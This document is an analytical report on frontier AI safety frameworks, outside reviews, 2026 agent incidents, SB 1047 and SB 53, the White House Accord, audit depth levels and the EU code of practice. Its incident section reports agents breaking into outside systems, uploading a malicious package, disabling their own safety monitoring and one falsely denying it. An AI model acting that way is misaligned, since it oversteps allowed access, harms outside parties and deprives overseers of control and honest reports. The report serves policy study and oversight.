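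These grades cover only what companies wrote, not whether they followed it. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. xAI also removed specific thresholds that had appeared in a draft, and Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded those thresholds. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the company's score does not reflect the removal of the pause or the new Risk Reports.

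Different graders also reach different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%, mainly because it also considered things outside the frameworks, such as safety research. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, which lets others check them, but they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

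*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers companies' wider behaviour. It gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need, but a customer who wants to misuse such a model can leave those controls out.

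Mistral was also one of six companies that had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues completed their study. DeepSeek never made the promise. Adoption is wide among the leading American developers but far from complete, and people who want to misuse a model can choose one from a company with weaker safeguards.

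### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. It grew out of ARC Evals, which advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy, but it has still criticised the company. The reviews began with a trial run in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside the report.

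In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised text during the review, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The reviews improved what Anthropic told the public, although the policy did not require any of them.

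In its second Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the lapses that the company disclosed. In one, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Outsiders would probably not have learned of these lapses without the report, which is an argument for the new policy over the old one.

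METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only to a lesser extent to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

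If METR is right, the low risk in July is weak evidence that the framework worked, because a company with no framework and equally limited models might also have posed a low risk. As the models improve, their limitations will also offer less protection. A reviewer with full access found that the monitoring was weaker than readers of the public report would have thought.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot of a few weeks in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*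 (November 2026), OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This is a large change from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, in which none of the 12 companies committed to not interfering with outside findings. METR's staff have the expertise to judge a safety plan, which the inspectors in American meat plants lacked. But unlike government inspectors, they have no legal power, so Anthropic can release a model they consider dangerous. It is too early to know whether their presence will change the company's decisions.

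### The agent incidents of 2026

Real incidents provide another kind of evidence. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

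Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

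None of these incidents came close to the frameworks' definitions of a catastrophe, but they are a warning because they show that both companies had serious gaps in their control of agents while their frameworks were in force. They do not show which company is safer, because the number of published cases depends on how carefully a company looks and how much it discloses. OpenAI's 19 cases could reflect worse behaviour, more agents or more openness than at a company that reported none.

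The incidents during Anthropic's tests also had a simple technical cause. A rule that dangerous cyber tests must run on computers with no physical connection to the internet would probably have prevented all four. Like the requirement for segregated ballast tanks on oil tankers, this rule would cover equipment, so an inspector could check compliance without judging how capable the model was or how convincing the company's safety argument was. The rule would make some tests less realistic, and it could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from weakening their monitoring, because those agents needed access to working systems to do their jobs.

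## American rules for frontier developers, 2024 to 2026

When AI companies began publishing safety frameworks, no American law required them to have one or to follow it. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener tried to change this with a bill, SB 1047. The governor vetoed it, and in 2025 California passed a less demanding law, SB 53, which some of the companies supported. In 2026 the federal government brought back outside audits, one of the duties California had dropped, but only as a voluntary commitment.

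### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 the developer would also have needed an annual independent audit, and a state agency would have written binding rules for the auditors.

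Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. They would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, imposed penalties for perjury on those who lied, and created a state agency to supervise the industry. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others asked for changes, legislators removed the agency and the perjury penalties. They also replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases, and made it harder for the state's attorney general to seek penalties before a model had caused harm.

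These concessions won over only some of the industry. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would discourage developers from sharing models openly, because they could not control what other people did with them.

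Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not people used the model for risky purposes. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

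This objection concerned the validity of a checkable criterion. An auditor with access to training records can count computing operations, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. However, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the limit of 10²⁶ operations and applied most of its duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, narrowing it further. The threshold was therefore probably not the decisive problem, though a poor threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

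### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose a different approach. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, included the first three. One version would also have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

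| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None | An auditor could watch a drill, but the public could not |
| Limits on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Follow the company's own framework | Depends on how definite the framework is |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Whether an audit took place, and how deep it went if the auditor publishes its scope |
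| Published documents | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Anyone can see whether they exist |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The delay, if the date of discovery is known |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Whether the channel exists; a court can judge retaliation |
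| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | The amount, once a court imposes it |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability | Courts would have decided who was at fault |

Most of the duties that disappeared would have changed how a company handles its models. Those that remained mostly concern what the company tells other people, and they are easier to check. A journalist can look for a framework on a company's website but would struggle to establish whether the company had taken reasonable care.

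SB 53 also sets lower fines than SB 1047, under which a developer that spent $100 million on computing could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Bad publicity might cost a company more, but the fine alone gives a large company little reason to delay a valuable product.

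SB 53, the weaker bill, had more support from the industry. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still objected that different laws in different states would burden start-ups. Because SB 53 is compulsory, it covers even large developers that never made a voluntary commitment, provided California can enforce its law against them.

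SB 53's most important provision requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes their voluntary promises legally enforceable, unlike chemical companies' pollution targets under Responsible Care. But each company still writes its own framework, and a promise to "consider appropriate measures" creates almost no legal risk compared with a commitment to halt work at a particular test score. A company can also make its promises vaguer later, because the law lets it revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

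Companies can also separate their legal duties from their other promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It later removed the policy's commitment to pause, but this did not automatically change its obligations under the California law.

### The first year of SB 53

Most leading American developers already had a safety framework when the law took effect, so it probably changed the legal force of these documents more than their number. The first public accusation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, which the group said required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging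 safety work.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal by itself for a long time, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect measures.

Because of SB 53, The Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law rather than just a promise, which made the accusation harder for OpenAI to ignore. But careful readers could disagree about whether OpenAI had violated this part of its framework, so it was not a verifiable criterion. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and the office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project could publicise the alleged violation but could not sue OpenAI under SB 53.

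Incident reports are even harder for the public to assess. Companies send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can count only the incidents that companies or victims disclose.

The law also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June injured nobody, so the incident probably fell outside both categories. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI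 agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied doing so may meet the first two conditions. The third is a matter of judgement, initially the developer's.

A low number in the first summary would therefore be weak evidence of safety. A count of every time an agent entered an outside system without permission would be more informative, because such break-ins are more common than catastrophes and victims could often confirm them.

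### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path in less time. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law on incident reporting, which it requires within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

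### Federal review with secret tests

The federal government opposed this kind of state law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state rules. The document accompanied another order, dated 2 June 2026, that led to a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release.

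The June order was mostly about cyber security. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, the order set up a clearinghouse for AI cyber security and called for classified benchmarking of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Officials with security clearance may be able to repeat these tests and agree on the results, but the public cannot see the tests or the level of ability that counts as dangerous. If the government lets a model through, outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were.

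There are good reasons to keep the test contents secret. Questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks could help an attacker, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But the government could publish its procedure, including which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the questions.

It also initially kept the procedure confidential. In September, advocacy groups wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework behind the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. A company could truthfully say it had taken part in a federal safety review, but customers could not judge what that meant.

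### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is at least public. It fits on a single page, not counting the signatures, and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control. Mascellino describes them:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
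- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools.

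Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the accord, as did Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Coverage of the leading American models is still high, partly because the accord has few specific requirements. It came after a series of break-ins by AI agents, when companies had good reason to show they were acting. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

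The accord had no deadlines at first. The signatories agreed to some in December, which Stan sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could confirm | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team exists | Its size, powers and access |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A contract exists | Who qualifies, what the audit covers and when it ends |
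| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The company has published it | How ambitious it must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The company says it has done so | What the standards must contain |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying | The committee met | What counts as compliance |

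The first four commitments have firm dates, but the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that missed the January date would not clearly have broken its commitment. The January standards are also internal. If a company publishes only a statement that it has them, outsiders have just a self-declaration, the form of assurance that proved unreliable among American defence contractors.

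The internal team has a similar problem, because under the accord a company could apparently have a team that only tests models, while nobody checks whether managers override the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes three areas that such a team could examine: models, including their dangerous abilities and their refusals of harmful requests; systems, such as the protection of weights and the monitoring of users; and governance, such as who can approve or block a release. A company could staff the team with its own employees, bring in specialists or outsource the whole job.

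### How two companies could both comply

The auditor is the accord's most important addition, because SB 53 does not require one. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different reviews.

The reviews could also have different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which the reviewer examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, in which the reviewer applies different methods to see whether the safety claims still hold. If a developer never tested whether its agents could disable their monitoring, a confirmatory review might find that all the developer's tests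 were sound, while a robustness review would be more likely to find the problem.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a scale for the depth of a review, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
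|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, and limited internal information | Anything the company conceals, and gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Important systems without their safeguards, samples of logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs and problems in areas it did not sample | $1 million or more |
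| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, relevant internal messages and any decision it wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose company A hires a small evaluation firm for a three-week AAL-1 review of its main chatbot. The evaluators have the same kind of access as a paying customer, with a few extra settings. They run their own tests of whether the chatbot will help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, read the company's description of its safeguards, and interview a few managers. They report that they found no evidence of serious danger.

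Company B gives its auditor six months for an audit at roughly AAL-2. The auditor tests several models with their safeguards removed, repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. It compares the written release procedure with records of actual releases, and asks employees what happens when a safety test threatens a launch date. It finds two releases in which managers skipped a required step.

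Both companies have kept their promise by hiring an external evaluator to assess whether their controls work. Company A paid perhaps half as much and received the more flattering report. Customers who do not read the details may conclude that company A is safer, which would give company B a reason to order a shallower review next year.

Company A's report could also be entirely accurate. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a true finding about one system can mislead people about the company. The auditor may examine the safest product while the company runs a more dangerous model internally. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, as when an agent combines many harmless steps. The model's weights may be easy to steal even if the public service is well protected.

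The choice of which systems to test limits what an audit can find. If one of a company's ten models has a serious flaw, an auditor who tests a single model chosen at random has at most a 10% chance of finding it, however good the tests are. Testing four models raises the maximum to 40%. If the company chooses which models to show, the chance may be zero.

### Closing the gap over auditors

The signatories could close part of the gap by naming a minimum level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They doubted that AAL-3 would be possible before 2027.

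The accord's timetable leaves little time for a deeper review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month before the board committee's target date, and an AAL-2 audit takes several months. At its first meeting, the committee would probably have only an audit plan, or at best the results of a quick audit, and would have to rely mainly on reports from the company's own staff. A deadline for finishing the first audit would fix this more effectively than the deadline for hiring an auditor.

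Much of an assurance level is easy to verify. The auditor can state how many months it worked, which models it tested, whether it could remove the safeguards and whom it interviewed, and another auditor could confirm this from the records. It is harder to determine what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI audits. They want auditors to follow common criteria but remain free to choose their methods and widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. The American authorities that turned to narrow tests for computer products gave up some of that freedom to get consistent results.

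An assurance level also describes the audit, not the company, so an AAL-2 auditor could establish with moderate confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. As with the levels in the Common Criteria, a buyer needs to know what the auditor examined and concluded, as well as how thorough the audit was. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and main findings, and Brundage and colleagues want them to list anything the auditor left out or the company refused to show.

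Independence needs its own definition. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped to design the controls it later reviews. The accord's second and third layers make this a practical concern, because a company could hire one firm to set up its internal audit team and then hire the same firm as its external auditor. A rule against doing both jobs would be easy to check.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that a lead auditor own no shares in the company, that people wait for a cooling-off period before moving between the company and an auditor, and that payment not depend on the result. They add that an audit firm should not rely too heavily on one client. Elsewhere, regulators often become concerned when a single client provides 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. Staying below that level would be difficult here, because a firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and had no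 other business, would earn almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of client.

Even then, an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to find ways to pay auditors that do not make them dependent on the company, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026. For example, an industry fund could pay the auditors and an independent body could assign them. Companies could then no longer pick a friendly auditor, but they would have to agree to fund reviews they could not control.

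Auditors also need oversight, so Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. A similar body for AI could read unredacted reports and withdraw accreditation from auditors that had overlooked obvious problems.

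Some people making these proposals would benefit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their interest is a reason to be sceptical of claims about how many audits the industry needs, or how expensive they should be. It does not weaken the criticism of the accord, because anyone can check that its text does not define an auditor. Some of the proposed rules, such as limits on income from one client, would also make the auditors' business harder.

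Cost is a weak objection to audits for the signatories. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that only just qualified as a large developer under SB 53. The same audit would cost a start-up with $5 million in revenue 20%, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller firms. A rule could require deeper audits only from developers of the most advanced models. The supply of independent auditors is a more serious constraint, because people who know enough about frontier models often hold shares in the companies that make them.

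### The dispute over binding rules

The accord's signatories disagree about whether it is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to do voluntarily. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

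The main argument for a binding law is that a company slowing down alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its own commitment to pause. If all companies have to wait 60 days, each loses less ground by waiting. A law would also cover American companies that declined to sign the accord, and a signatory could not simply withdraw when a commitment became burdensome.

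Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry, or its largest companies, gets regulators to serve its interests. Anthropic can easily afford lawyers and evaluators and withstand a two-month delay, but a smaller rival might not survive the expense and the wait. Established companies sometimes support rules that suit them. In the 1960s the oil companies campaigned for discharge limits that their own crews could meet, and Anthropic helped to soften SB 1047 before giving it qualified support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. These competitors may share a real concern, or an interest in keeping other companies out.

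The strength of the charge depends on whom the law covers. If it applied to every developer, the fixed costs would favour the largest companies. If it exempted small ones, as most of SB 53 does, the burden would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The proposed wait would disadvantage the leader most, because its competitors would have time to catch up. A company could still gain if only the safeguards it already used counted under the law, so legislators would have to examine each requirement separately.

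Companies can also use political influence to avoid regulation. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who attended the White House meeting, and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. A voluntary approach therefore doesn't guarantee protection against regulatory capture, although this doesn't prove that the donation affected federal policy.

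A better objection to parts of the plan is that officials who can block "risky" training must decide how much risk is too much, and nobody has yet written a reliable test for that. Without one, they could stop useful work by mistake or approve dangerous work under pressure. The requirement to admit evaluators is much easier to enforce, since an inspector can confirm that they have desks, passwords and permission to publish. A waiting period falls between the two. Anyone with access to the company's records could count 60 days, but the law would first have to define how much better a model must be before the count begins.

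## The European Union's code of practice and technical standards for AI

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, sets out broad duties and leaves the details of how companies can meet them to other documents. Legislators could therefore agree that a high-risk AI system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without deciding what that level was.

European law has treated ordinary products this way since the 1980s. The law on toys, for example, forbids parts that a small child could choke on. Under the European toy standard, an inspector tests for this by putting the part into a small cylinder. If the part fits entirely inside, the toy is unsuitable for children under three.

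The toy standard is a harmonised standard, meaning that a European standards body wrote it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that the company complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove in another way that it meets the law.

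The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, so the Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply either way. Following the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, although it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

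### What the code requires

The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version* (2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial online copy by one of the drafters and includes a statement from the independent experts who led the work.

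The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The drafters assumed this would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

A company that signs the code must write a safety framework covering at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. But the company itself sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable. Two companies could set very different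 limits on help with biological weapons and both follow the code, as long as each could justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which can be interpreted in different ways, but some of the supporting details are more specific. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the relevant criminals could, and 20 working days is usually enough time for a test. The company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. An official might be able to tell from these samples whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it refused.

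Independent outsiders must evaluate the model too. Unlike the White House accord, the code defines independence. The evaluator may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A company can skip this step if its model is no riskier than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. It can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. An official can easily confirm that the call took place, but not that the company was right to turn down the people who answered it. The AI Office has been working with experts on qualification requirements for evaluators, which would make such rejections easier to judge.

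Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, while the public gets a summary at most. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the full one. Companies must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

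Incident reports have fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

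A cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is hurt, unlike loss of control under SB 53. Companies can still disagree with the AI Office about which breaches are "serious".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went far beyond the industry's practice at the time. That judgment is most convincing on outside scrutiny, which the companies' own frameworks did little to protect. Under the code, companies must give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. The chapter changed much less about who decides how much risk is acceptable.

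### What changed between the drafts

An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), contained many more numbers. It proposed performance indicators, most of them with targets. At the highest risk tier, 80% of a company's evaluations should be state of the art and 50% should have been reproduced. Large companies should spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) removed all the indicators, tightened the reporting duties instead and told readers not to expect indicators in the final text.

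The drafters did not explain the decision directly, but their drafting principles warn against unnecessary proxy measures and rules that companies could get around. The target for research hours had both problems, since a company could reach 10% by relabelling ordinary testing. The 80% target was also open to interpretation, because the second draft counted a method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best. If a company ran ten evaluations, one auditor might count nine as state of the art and another only seven, so the company would pass with the first and fail with the second. Losing the target for reproduced evaluations mattered more, because an auditor could have counted those, whereas the final code requires only that evaluations be reproducible.

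The final code gives companies more freedom than the second draft in how they protect a model's weights, but keeps a similar standard for the result. The second draft required companies to meet Security Level 3, a benchmark from RAND. Under the final code, each company sets its own security goal and may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose. That goal must include protection against roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have no existing access to the company. This description closely follows RAND's account of the attackers that Level 3 should stop. A company could test its security by hiring a team of that size to attempt the theft, although a failed attempt would not prove that every such team would fail.

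The range of risks that companies must assess narrowed during drafting. The second draft required every company to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The final code mentions discrimination only as an example of what a company might consider when it looks for further risks. One likely reason is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler models can also discriminate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the third draft had considerably weaker safeguards than the first and covered fewer risks.

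The institute did welcome one change in the third draft, which made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Outside assessment was among the most disputed parts of the code. The European think tank interface (2025) argued that strict outside assessments were vital. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry groups called them "burdensome". The requirement survived with its two exceptions, so industry pressure did not weaken every part of the text.

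### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft also signed. Google warned, however, that the AI Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, and objected to anything that departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets.

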